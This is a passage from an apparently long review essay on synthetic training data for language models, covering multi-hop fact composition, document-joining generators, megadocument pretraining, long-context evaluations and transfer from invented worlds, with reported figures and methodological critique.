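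The model learned much less from the explicit sentences, even though they contain the same facts plus the friend's name. The likely reason is that the model can reduce its training loss on these sentences without connecting Ashford to Marcus. "Delia Crane" appears before "Ashford", and the model has already learned where Delia was born, so it can predict the town from her name. In the implicit sentence, the only name available for predicting the town is Marcus Halloway's, as in the test question.

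So a generator that always names the bridge entity may write text that is clear to people but of little help to a student model that must answer directly. This may not hold for larger students, since Balesni and colleagues' Llama 3 8B learned some direct links from documents that did name the spouse. That model is about 65 times as large as Karmim and colleagues' main model and had far more pretraining.

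### Why the second fact is harder to use

Karmim and colleagues' held-out people never appeared in combined text in any position, so the experiment can't show which position matters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two positions separately. An eight-layer transformer was trained on 40,000 made-up facts linking 2,000 symbols representing entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts also appeared in the 273,600 combined training examples. Each test question combined two facts in a way that was not in the training data. The questions were of four kinds, depending on whether both facts, only the first, only the second or neither had appeared in other combinations during training.

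| First fact practised in combinations | Second fact practised in combinations | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 1.00 |
| No | Yes | Clear gains, later in training | 0.97 |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 0.97 |
| No | No | Near chance | 0.84 |

When the standard model had seen a fact only on its own, it could use that fact as the first step in a combined question but not as the second. Zhang and colleagues explain this by what each layer learns. When the model learns "Odo was born in Lund" as a single fact, its lower layers learn to produce "Lund" from "Odo" and "born", and its upper layers only pass that answer to the output. In the combined question, the lower layers work out Odo from Mara, so the upper layers would have to look up Odo's birthplace, which they never learned to do for this fact.

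Several experiments support the explanation. For single facts, a simple linear formula could predict the final layer's state from the fifth layer's state almost perfectly, which suggests that the upper layers did little more than translate a finished answer. The formula was much less accurate for combined questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained just the upper layers on the unpractised single facts, presented as internal states instead of symbols. This substantially improved performance on both failing groups, even though the extra training included no combined questions.

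The explanation also fits the two earlier studies, although neither tested it. Pretraining text uses the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala in many contexts, so a model may have already learned to retrieve it from another fact. The fact about Nadia's favourite language was new, but it came first in the chain, and the standard transformer can handle a new fact in that position. In the example with Russ, Hay and Showing, the second fact was new as well. Karmim and colleagues' held-out people correspond to the last row of the table.

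A looped transformer runs the same layers twice, so the second pass can look up a fact with the layers that learned it. Looping produced the scores in the last column. On ordinary-language questions about real-world facts from Wikidata, looped models trained from scratch scored 0.74 to 0.79 when only the second fact was unpractised and 0.62 to 0.66 when both facts were.

But looping may not work in normal pretraining. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies train models to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. When they trained on every token, a standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost none of the questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a combined example. They then designed three looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the same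 form as an input word. Two of the three were almost perfect when trained only on answers, but with training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the models still recalled both facts.

### Practising a fact without giving away the answer

If models lack practice with the second fact, training text might supply it without stating any of the combinations in the test. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a method for changing individual facts in a trained model, takes a similar approach. The researchers first studied how Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer two-hop questions about real facts. In a question about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, for example, they replaced the model's internal state for France with the one for China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Such swaps had the expected effect in 85% of cases for Llama and 97% for Qwen, so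 these models do use the bridge entity as an intermediate step on at least some questions.

When Llama answered correctly, the bridge entity was detectable at the end of the question in 68% of cases, first appearing on average around layer 13 of 32. When Llama knew both facts but never successfully used the second one after any first fact, the bridge entity was detectable there in only 18% of cases, first appearing on average around layer 21. In these failures, the bridge entity either never reached the end of the question, where the model needed it, or reached it in too late a layer to be used.

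Yao and colleagues train a model on tasks that require it to use a new fact as one step in a longer problem. To avoid leaking test answers, they attach a temporary, arbitrary feature to an entity. For example, they call Japan the green country and then ask for the capital of the green country. The model has to identify Japan from the colour and then give its capital. For Odo, the equivalent would be to call him the man in the green coat and then ask where the man in the green coat was born.

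On a benchmark of questions that depend on changed facts, Llama 3 70B scored 65.4% after this training and 53.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. It answered the individual steps about equally well (93.5% and 93.1%), so the difference probably comes from how well it could use the facts. The gap was larger for the 8B model, 57.3% against 27.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning also taught that model fewer of the individual facts.

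This is some of the best evidence that synthetic text can help a student combine facts without the generator combining them first. The method also takes less work in principle, because each fact needs only a few practice texts and nobody has to search through all the pairs. But the tests changed facts about real people and countries, so the students could rely on a lot of existing knowledge. Showing that the method works for two new facts would take another experiment.

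### Larger models and real facts

The controlled studies used small or medium-sized models. Much larger models can combine real facts without writing out intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required them to answer immediately. In some runs, the question was followed by filler, a count from 1 to 300, which gives a model more computation but no information.

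| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and chose facts unlikely to appear together. He also avoided first steps too familiar to really count as a step, such as identifying the 17th US president. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's score at slightly under 10%. Opus 4's reasoning can be switched off, and it still did far better than GPT-4, so the improvement is probably real.

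*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning turned off. Using real facts that they knew individually, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. These models therefore combine facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt.

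Models don't acquire that ability automatically, however. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave newly pretrained models seven short sentences that included three people's birth years and three statements, each saying that two people were born in the same year. To find the birth year they were asked for, the models had to combine one of those statements with one of the birth years. Even after a trillion tokens of pretraining, most did no better than guessing among the three years. Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% accuracy, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

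Karmim and colleagues conclude that models can't combine facts about entities they have never seen in combined text. That may be true of their models without limiting what larger ones can do with famous facts. Atomic numbers and Nobel laureates appear in a huge variety of texts, so models get a lot of training in recalling them from other facts. A fact from one company's manuals doesn't appear in such varied texts, even after a generator has paraphrased it a hundred times. The largest model that Balesni and colleagues trained on two new facts was GPT-4o, released in 2024, and newer models may do better.

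### Generators that join documents

If a student model can't be relied on to combine new facts, the generator can combine them in the synthetic data. EntiGraph never connects facts from different documents, but *Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that does.

1. A language model lists the entities in every paragraph of the source corpus.
2. The method links two entities if they appear in the same paragraph, which produces a graph of the whole corpus.
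3. Starting from each entity, it follows links to neighbouring entities and picks paragraphs about them that resemble the starting paragraph, often from other documents.
4. The generator receives the chosen paragraphs and writes a narrative that connects them, followed by a question that needs the whole chain and a step-by-step answer.

For rare entities with few links, the generator compares two of them instead. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the generator and Llama 3 8B Instruct as the student. They tested the student on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles from late 2023 in which each question needs evidence from several articles. The student scored 55.3% before training, 70.9% after training on synthetic text 1.5 times the size of the source, and 74.1% at 4.5 times. Training on EntiGraph text helped only a little, and scores levelled off or fell beyond 1.5 times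 the source size.

The trained student scored 73.2% without access to the articles, about the same as the untrained student with RAG (73.5%). Adding RAG to the trained student lowered its score to 70.7%, whereas in Han and colleagues' experiments it always helped.

These results show that joining documents can be useful, but they don't show that the student learned to combine facts. The generator is instructed to combine the paragraphs, write the question and work out the answer. If it joined the same two articles that a test question draws on, the student may only have had to remember the result. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the articles matched.

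The comparison with EntiGraph doesn't settle the question either, because joining documents isn't the only difference between the two methods. Synthesize-on-Graph also gives the student practice in answering questions step by step, while EntiGraph writes prose. That practice may help by itself, since in Han and colleagues' work even questions about patients raised scores on stories. A fairer baseline would give the generator the same instructions but take all the paragraphs from one article. Jiang and colleagues did restrict the method to single articles on QuALITY, where it performed slightly worse than EntiGraph, but each question in that benchmark can be answered from one article.

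An untrained student model answered more than half the test questions correctly without seeing the articles, so many answers must be guessable or known from elsewhere. Training on randomly paired comparisons alone raised the score to 63.7%, even though those texts followed no links between entities. Some of the improvement therefore came from something other than correctly linked chains, perhaps from reading more about the articles. Longer chains alone did not raise the score. When the synthetic text was 4.5 times the size of the source, joining two paragraphs gave 74.0%, three gave 71.9% and four gave 69.3%.

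The generator may also invent connections. The main prompt requires a story in which each fragment causes the next, but two news reports that mention the same company may have no causal relation. *WRAP++* (2026), which joins linked web documents, uses stricter instructions. The generator must write questions that are hard to answer from one document alone and spell out the chain of facts before the answer. This improves the questions, but makes it even clearer that the generator combined the facts, rather than the student. The chain also names the bridge entity, as in the explicit format that taught Karmim and colleagues' small models almost nothing about answering directly. This format may still suit a student that writes out its reasoning.

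*EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents down more thoroughly. It reduces the corpus to a list of entities with short descriptions, merges duplicates and groups the descriptions by similarity of meaning, regardless of source document. It then writes question-answer pairs from a single group, from related groups or from groups on different subjects. The student was again Llama 3 8B Instruct, and many test questions required information from several parts of the corpus.

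On ten unrelated Wikipedia articles, the most varied of three collections, EmbGen scored 7.2% with 5 million training tokens, against 6.4% for the best rival method. With 20 million tokens, the scores were 6.8% and 3.6%. Lenin and colleagues describe these as relative gains of 12.5% and 88.9%, but the test had only 250 questions, so the gains amount to two and eight more correct answers. For each comparison, the researchers also used whichever of six EmbGen configurations scored highest on that same test. With 20 million tokens, the default configuration scored 3.6%, the same as the best rival.

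Removing questions that drew on different subjects did not consistently lower the scores, as it should have if mixing subjects taught students to combine distant facts. Scores rose slightly on the two more uniform collections at both training sizes. On the ten unrelated articles, the number of correct answers fell from 18 to 5 with 5 million tokens, but only from 9 to 8 with 20 million. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and groups on a single subject can also contain facts from several documents.

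To test whether the student combines facts, researchers would need the generator to join some pairs of documents and leave others separate, as Karmim and colleagues did with people. They would then compare the student's answers to questions about the two kinds of pair, with and without a chain of thought. If the student could answer questions about pairs the generator had never joined, it would have combined the facts itself. Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that it might well succeed when it can write out its reasoning, in which case the joined text may be most useful as practice.

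## What do long-context tests show about synthetic data?

Researchers use the term "long-context test" for three different measurements. Suppose a firm has a 300-page company history. A tester can put the whole history in a model's prompt and ask questions about it. The tester can also train a student model on synthetic text about the history, then ask the same questions without including the history in the prompt. Or the tester can measure how well the student model predicts long documents on other subjects.

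| Measurement | Where the long text is | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long prompt | In the prompt | The student has become better at finding and using information in front of it |
| Closed-book questions about a long source | Only in the training data, often in rewritten form | The student has learned what the source contains |
| Loss on other long texts | In front of the student, which predicts it token by token | The student predicts text better, whether or not it uses distant passages |

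The closed-book QuALITY scores measure how well the student remembers long articles. They don't show whether it can handle a long prompt, because it only has to process a short question. A student can also get better at reading long prompts without learning any new facts.

### Turning one document into a megadocument

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, asked how much a fixed stock of human text can teach a small model when computing power is no constraint. Their source corpus was 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens, and they trained a student with 300 million parameters from scratch. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote up to 32 new texts per document. They compared three ways of making and arranging these texts:

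- In simple rephrasing, the generator rewrites each document as a Wikipedia article, up to 32 times with random sampling. The researchers shuffle all the articles together with one copy of each original.
- In stitching, they place all the rephrasings of one document next to each other, with the original at the end. They call the result a megadocument. With 32 rephrasings it averages about 24,000 tokens.
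- For inserted rationales, they cut the original into equal pieces, 33 of them if they want 32 rationales. At each cut, the generator reads what comes before and after and writes the background knowledge and reasoning that lead from one to the other. The rationales then go into the document at the cuts, which also produces a megadocument.

For example, a rationale between "Mara is married to Odo" and "Odo was born in Lund" might explain that Lund is a town in Sweden. At 32 cuts, pieces of the original about 38 tokens long alternate with rationales of about 424 tokens, so the original makes up less than a tenth of the text.

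With all three methods, the student also trained repeatedly on the original documents in a separate stream, and the researchers tuned the share of training from each stream. In a small test of stitching with two rephrasings per document, adding the stream of originals lowered the loss from 3.521 to 3.456, about 70% of the total improvement.

The main measure was the loss on ordinary web text kept out of training. The best student trained only on the real documents reached 3.55, and 32 simple rephrasings per document lowered this to 3.41. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 35 and 30, meaning that the student's uncertainty fell from that of a choice among 35 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 30. Training on imitation encyclopaedia articles had improved the student's predictions of web text, so it had learned more than their style.

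### How much real text the synthetic text replaces

To put such differences in context, Kim and colleagues convert them into data efficiency, which is how many times more real text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. They take a curve from earlier work that predicts the loss after training on $D$ tokens of real text:

$$L(D) = 1.89 + \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}}.$$

If a method lowers the loss from $L_0$ to $L_1$, its data efficiency is therefore

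$$\left(\frac{L_0 - 1.89}{L_1 - 1.89}\right)^{1/0.23}.$$

For simple rephrasing, this is $(1.66/1.52)^{4.35}$, or about 1.47. The reported figure is 1.48, and the difference comes from rounding the losses. The last column of the table gives the rise in average accuracy on three sets of general questions.

| Method, with 32 texts per document | Data efficiency | Equivalent amount of real text | Rise in accuracy |
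|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rephrasing | 1.48 | 296 million tokens | 5% |
| Stitching | 1.64 | 328 million tokens | 6% |
| Inserted rationales | 1.80 | 360 million tokens | 9% |

Simple rephrasing took about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens to replace 96 million real ones, or about 39 synthetic tokens for each real one. That trade makes sense only when real text is scarce and computing is cheap. Data efficiency includes only the 200 million tokens in the source corpus, not the far larger amount of text used to train the generator. It measures how much a model can gain from a small corpus when a capable generator is already available.

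Simple rephrasing and stitching use the same kind of rephrasings in a different order, so extra facts in the text cannot explain why stitching did better. One reason seems to be that megadocuments let the student train about five times as long before it overfits. When the researchers trained on megadocuments with the settings that suited simple rephrasing, the megadocuments still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of texts per document.

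The student can process only 4,096 tokens at a time (its context window), so it sees a few related texts together rather than a whole megadocument. Putting the original after its rewritings worked slightly better than putting it before them. Kim and colleagues suspect that the student learns more by reconstructing a detailed original from vaguer rewritings than by doing the reverse, an idea they take from the work on epiplexity.

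### Long papers, Wikipedia and code

They also measured the loss on three kinds of text that tend to be long. On computer science papers from arXiv, stitching lowered the loss by 0.14 and inserting rationales lowered it by 0.19, apparently compared with simple rephrasing. The better megadocument method beat simple rephrasing by 0.24 on Python code and by 0.08 on English Wikipedia articles. Its advantage on ordinary web text was 0.07, so the Wikipedia result shows little extra gain on long documents. Simple rephrasing may have been harder to beat on Wikipedia because all its synthetic text imitated Wikipedia.

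Kim and colleagues compared 216 combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a guard against overfitting), number of passes and mixing share, and chose among them by the loss on web text alone. If they had picked the combination that did best on the papers, some of the improvement there would have been luck. They didn't use papers, Wikipedia or code to choose settings, so those results are a held-out test of whether the improvement carries over to other text. However, the generator may have been trained on similar papers and code, so the test is not held out from the generator.

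Another check suggests the benefit has little to do with length. The researchers split 1,000 validation documents from the web into a shorter and a longer half. The shorter documents had a median length of 304 tokens and a maximum of 621. The advantage of megadocuments over simple rephrasing grew in the same way on both halves. A document of 304 tokens has no distant passages to look back to, so the student must have become better at predicting text in general.

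Average loss on long documents depends mostly on nearby words, so it is a weak measure of whether a model uses distant text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text from which a model could still predict the next token. In long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases. They included only predictions that the model got right with the full text, which may leave out some of the hardest cases.

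Perplexity can improve even while the model fails completely at the task. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* reports that a method for extending Llama 2's context window lowered perplexity on arithmetic problems 16,384 tokens long from over 100 to 15.38. On the digits of the answers, however, perplexity was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that guessing digits at random would give.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of similar size on the same data and then extended their context windows. Loss during the extension explained only 6% of the variation in how well the models handled long prompts. The models differed in architecture, so loss might be a better guide when only the training text differs. LongPPL, which is perplexity computed only on tokens that depend on distant text, is a more promising measure. According to *A Comprehensive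 Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), it tracks performance on long-context tasks much more closely than ordinary perplexity does.

### Does the outside generator explain the gain?

A 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens cannot follow instructions reliably, so Kim and colleagues had to use a much stronger outside model to generate the synthetic data. They give three reasons to think the student model's improvement did not come only from the stronger model's knowledge.

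They repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter student. It started from a lower loss, but all three methods helped it more than they had helped the smaller student, by at least 0.06. If the gain depended on the student being much weaker than the generator, the larger student should have gained less. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on its own rephrasings of the QuALITY articles and improved its accuracy by 16.6%, against at most 3.5% from repeated training on the original articles. Finally, they point to computer vision, where training on blurred or otherwise altered images helps models of almost every size.

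The larger student's results are suggestive at best. The student was still trained on only 200 million real tokens, so it had learned far less than the generator, and a larger model can learn more of whatever the generator adds. The QuALITY experiment is stronger evidence because it used no outside teacher, but it tested recall of a source rather than prediction of unrelated text.

Neither result shows whether the gains from inserted rationales depend on what the generator already knew. The prompt for these rationales asks the generator for "any missing background knowledge", and Kim and colleagues say they are more concerned about the generator's influence here than with rephrasing. Inserted rationales gave the highest data efficiency, 1.80, so that figure is also the one most likely to depend on the generator's prior knowledge.

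### Training on invented long documents

Whether synthetic data can teach a model to read long prompts is easier to test when the training text contains no useful facts. Wan and Chen (2026), in *LongZero*, had a model invent all of its own training documents:

1. The model writes a short outline of a fictional world, with 8 to 14 people, firms, places or products. The outline includes four questions that each require three to five linked facts, the answers, and decoy facts such as the name of a firm's director when the question is about its founder.
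2. It distributes the facts over eight documents, so that each question draws on several of them.
3. It writes the documents one at a time, in forms such as obituaries and trade news.
4. It tries to answer its own questions with the documents in the prompt. Wan and Chen keep only questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.
5. They train the model with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. Here the reward is for matching the answer in the outline.

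Fixing the answers first helps because a model that reads long texts poorly cannot write reliable questions about them. Some errors still get through. In one world that passed the filter, the documents name two different founders of the same railway. Wan and Chen also added tasks in which the model must find and repeat a particular text from a long conversation.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on five long-prompt benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 57.4. The largest gain was on 824 questions about real Wikipedia articles, from 51.3% to 55.8%. The model could not have answered those questions using facts about fictional railways, so it must have learned something about reading or answering. The question about Ines and Pavel showed the same kind of transfer. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved by only one point on average.

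Training on questions that a 397-billion-parameter model had written about real documents raised the 4B model's average less than LongZero did, to 56.0. Wan and Chen conclude that a stronger generator does not guarantee better training data. But LongZero's advantage may come partly from length, because its reasoning tasks had a median of 19,400 tokens, while the prompts in the other training set had a median of about 4,700.

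They also claim that the skills carry over to much longer inputs, but their evidence for this is thin. On LongBench v2, which groups questions by input length, accuracy rose by 6.1 percentage points on short inputs but by only 0.9 on medium and long ones. On another test, which had 100 questions with 72,000 to 115,000 tokens of documents each, the gain was three points.

*LoongRL* (2025) provides better evidence on length. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took existing questions that require several documents and added irrelevant documents until the prompt reached about 16,000 tokens. They then hid each question at the end of a chain of random codes, each leading to the next elsewhere in the text, and added other chains that led to decoy questions. After reinforcement learning on a mixture of these and simpler tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 48.9% to 72.4%.

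Three of the five sets came from the same collections as the training questions. On the other two, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 58.4% and from 46.0% to 63.6%, so the gain was not limited to collections used in training. Training on ordinary padded questions instead of the chains gave an average of 66.2%, so most of the gain did not require the chains.

The improvement also held for prompts longer than those used in training. On questions about stories of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 57.2%. On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, it rose from 69.4% to 76.8% at 128,000 tokens, eight times the training length. The training mixture included 1,024 retrieval tasks modelled on RULER, so the RULER result shows transfer to a new length but not to a new kind of task. The model's answers also grew longer during training, so some of the gain may come from writing out more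 reasoning.

Both methods reward correct answers, which is very different from continued pretraining on rewritten documents. *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) comes closer to ordinary training. It trained a model on instructions paired with synthetic documents written to fit them, and the model improved on longer prompts and on tasks absent from training. Adding long texts unrelated to the instructions brought no further improvement, so length alone does not seem to teach the skill.

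### When the question repeats the words of the passage

The simplest long-prompt test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text, the "haystack", and asks about it. If the needle is "Mara's firm makes clocks" and the question is "What does Mara's firm make?", a model can find the needle by matching the phrase "Mara's firm". Transformers are very good at such matching. Wang and colleagues' 7B model scored 100% on a needle test after training, but this is weak evidence that it understood the text.

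*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) found that in the standard needle test, about 90% of the question's words also appear in the needle, and introduced a test in which about 7% do. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony.

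In a comparison at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 98.5% when the question shared its key words with the needle (the sentence the model had to find), 56.2% when the model had to make one association and 25.9% when it had to make two. The models did much better on the same questions with short texts, so lack of knowledge does not explain the low scores. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy also dropped severely when the question's key words appeared in an irrelevant sentence instead of the needle.

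These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest current ones may do much better. Small models still have the problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that, with a 32,000-token context, Qwen3-4B answered 75.4% of the questions in an ordinary question-answering task but only 4.0% in NoLiMa.

Synthetic training tasks can have the same flaw as the tests. A model can follow Wang and colleagues' chains by matching identical codes, although it must still reason about the question at the end. Matching is less useful under Wan and Chen's instructions, because questions must describe the linking entities instead of naming them, and the decoys mention the same entities as the real evidence. To check whether a student trained on simple retrieval tasks has learned more than matching, a tester could hide the sentence about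 Mara's firm and ask whose employees work with pendulums.

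## Does training on synthetic text help with subjects the source never mentions?

A source can supply facts only about its own subjects, but a skill learned from it may be useful for others. For example, a student model that learns to link facts from text about Mara and Odo may also be able to link facts about Ines and Pavel in a new text.

Open-book tests supply the facts, so they are well suited to detecting a skill that transfers to unrelated subjects. A closed-book gain on an unrelated subject is harder to interpret, because training may only have made it easier for the student model to use information it had already learned.

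### Worlds invented by a program

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, trained small language models on questions about invented worlds and tested them on questions about the real one. An ordinary computer program wrote the training text from templates and fixed rules, without a language model. They trained each model on one of four datasets, with 10,000 questions in each:

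- For PhantomWiki, the program invents 25 people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes an encyclopaedia-style article about each. It then chains relations into questions, such as who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching. The questions require one to nine steps from article to article.
- For GSM-∞, it generates a random series of 2 to 20 calculations and turns it into a school-style word problem.
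- For the family puzzles, it generates a family tree and asks how two people in it are related.
- For the knights-and-knaves puzzles, it generates statements by two to six people and asks which of them always lie.

The prompt contains all the evidence, such as the 25 PhantomWiki articles, and some worked examples. The model writes several answers to each question, usually 16, with its reasoning. A program then compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. PhantomWiki questions can have several correct names, so a partly correct list earns partial credit. The advantage of answer $i$ among $G$ answers is

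$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{stdev}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. Reinforcement learning makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from, so the training set needs some questions that it can already get right occasionally.

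The four main students were three Qwen models and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, ranging from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Kabra and colleagues tested them on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue require combining two to four facts from Wikipedia passages. CofCA has similar questions, rewritten so that memorised facts no longer help, and SynthWorlds-RM has questions with up to six steps. Every prompt included both the necessary passages and irrelevant ones.

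Training on the fictional worlds improved performance on all five benchmarks. For Qwen3-0.6B trained on PhantomWiki, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit, rose by 56% to 131%, depending on the benchmark. These percentages are large partly because the model started low, at 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue.

### Why fiction helps, and what it leaves open

The invented worlds contain no real facts, so no model can have learned the answer to a HotpotQA question from them. Training might still have helped the models recall Wikipedia articles from pretraining. Kabra and colleagues therefore tested the models on three new PhantomWiki worlds and on new GSM-∞ problems, where recalling Wikipedia would not help. Performance improved at every level of difficulty, including on questions with more steps than any in training. These tests used the same templates as the training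 questions, so they show transfer to new facts and longer chains of reasoning but not to new wording, which the real benchmarks do have.

The reasoning also improved, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. MuSiQue and CofCA provide the correct answer to each intermediate step, and these answers appeared more often in the models' reasoning as training went on. (The models had the facts in front of them and could write out their steps, so there is no conflict with the failures of models that must combine remembered facts in a single step.)

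Generating the text with a program has a clear advantage in an experiment, because a program has no knowledge of the world that could leak into the text. But the results are not direct evidence about a language model rewriting a source corpus. A program can only produce the types of question its author designed, with answers that another program can check. That would leave out much of a company's files and all the questions in QuALITY about an author's attitude.

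Training on real questions from the benchmarks worked better than training on fictional ones. The benefits were less consistent with Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started from higher scores. Kabra and colleagues had to use less favourable settings for these models because of limited memory, with only four answers per question for the largest, so it is unclear whether the method works less well on stronger models or these runs were just poorly tuned.

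Training on altered real documents can teach a similar skill. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on synthetic tasks built from modified public documents and tested it on tasks that supply new information in the prompt. Most of the improvement came on fictional material. On public documents, accuracy rose only from 9.0% to 14.1%, though those tasks may have been harder. If the model had mainly learned facts from the public documents it trained on, we would expect it to improve more on public documents than on fictional material.

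### Rewritten web pages

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* is closer to the usual situation, because a language model writes the training text from a limited corpus. Its method, SynPro, rewrites every web page in two ways. Rephrasing changes the wording and removes clutter, but keeps the page's content and structure. Reformatting turns the page into another format, such as a question with an answer, a comparison or a chain of reasoning.

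The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the generator to write well, stay faithful to the page and produce text useful to the student at its current stage. When the student stopped improving, they updated the generator and had it write a new batch. They repeated this for three rounds, after which further rounds no longer helped.

The main comparison used a student with 1.1 billion parameters and 2.2 billion tokens of web text. The SynPro student predicted three held-out text collections better. It also did better on LAMBADA and COPA, two tests that neither kind of rewriting imitates. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in COPA, it chooses which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect. The student also improved on MMLU, a set of exam questions on which guessing gets 25% of answers right.

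| Training text | LAMBADA | COPA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source pages, repeated | 35.8 | 63.0 | 30.5 |
| Source pages and rephrasings by an earlier method, RePro | 37.7 | 72.0 | 31.6 |
| Source pages and SynPro text | 40.1 | 73.0 | 33.3 |

RePro only rephrases text, so practice with questions cannot explain its gains. Those gains are nearly as large as SynPro's on COPA, but less than half as large on the other two tests.

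One part of SynPro's reward could improve benchmark scores by making the synthetic text resemble the tests. It scores text by how much easier the text becomes for the student to predict after training on FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks, so the generator may learn to imitate such tasks. Without this part of the reward, a smaller student with 400 million parameters kept about two thirds of the average gain on nine benchmarks, so this part contributes to the improvement but does not explain most of it.

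Billions of tokens of web text touch on a huge range of subjects. The results show that a student model can improve on text and tasks unlike its synthetic training text, but not that it can improve on subjects its source never mentions.

### Gains that stay with a format or a subject

Some of the same 400-million-parameter student's gains closely follow the form of the training text. The table compares results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

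| Synthetic text added to the source | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 35.2% |
| Rephrased pages | 34.2% | 38.3% |
| Reformatted pages | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| Both | 38.8% | 38.7% |

Training on reformatted pages helped the student with questions but not with continuations, while training on rephrased pages helped mostly with continuations. Both sets of pages came from the same source, so the difference cannot be due to which documents the student could draw on.

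Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found a similar split in larger experiments. They trained students with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens. Half the tokens came from ordinary web text and half from web text that a small language model had rewritten as tables, FAQs, maths problems or tutorials. For comparison, they trained another student on DCLM, the best of the web collections they tried.

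With the default generator, all four formats raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 13.77 to between 14.30 and 15.31. But the gains were uneven. With the best generator, tables raised the SQuAD reading-comprehension score by 18.72 points, and FAQs raised the score on ARC, a set of science questions, by 7.92 points. All the formats did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. For example, tables scored 7.66 on HellaSwag, while DCLM scored 9.25.

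The instructions for making tables also asked for a question and answer about each table, which makes the large gain on SQuAD less surprising. Students trained only on the rewritten text did worse than those trained on the mixture. Without the mixture, FAQs and tutorials scored 13.12 and 12.32, below DCLM, and only maths problems remained clearly above it, at 15.20. Mixing in ordinary web text mainly restored performance on tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing data that is better in general with data whose format suits the benchmark, and their averages could reflect either.

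Other gains stay within a subject. *SIMIT* (2026) generated synthetic training data for particular benchmarks and tested vision-language models, which process images and text, on other benchmarks. The average gain was 4.3% across 25 pairs of benchmarks from the same domain and 0.5% across 25 pairs from different domains. *When Domains Interact* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, found that models reached about 97% on a logic test only after training on logic. They levelled off at roughly 30% after training on mathematics or science.

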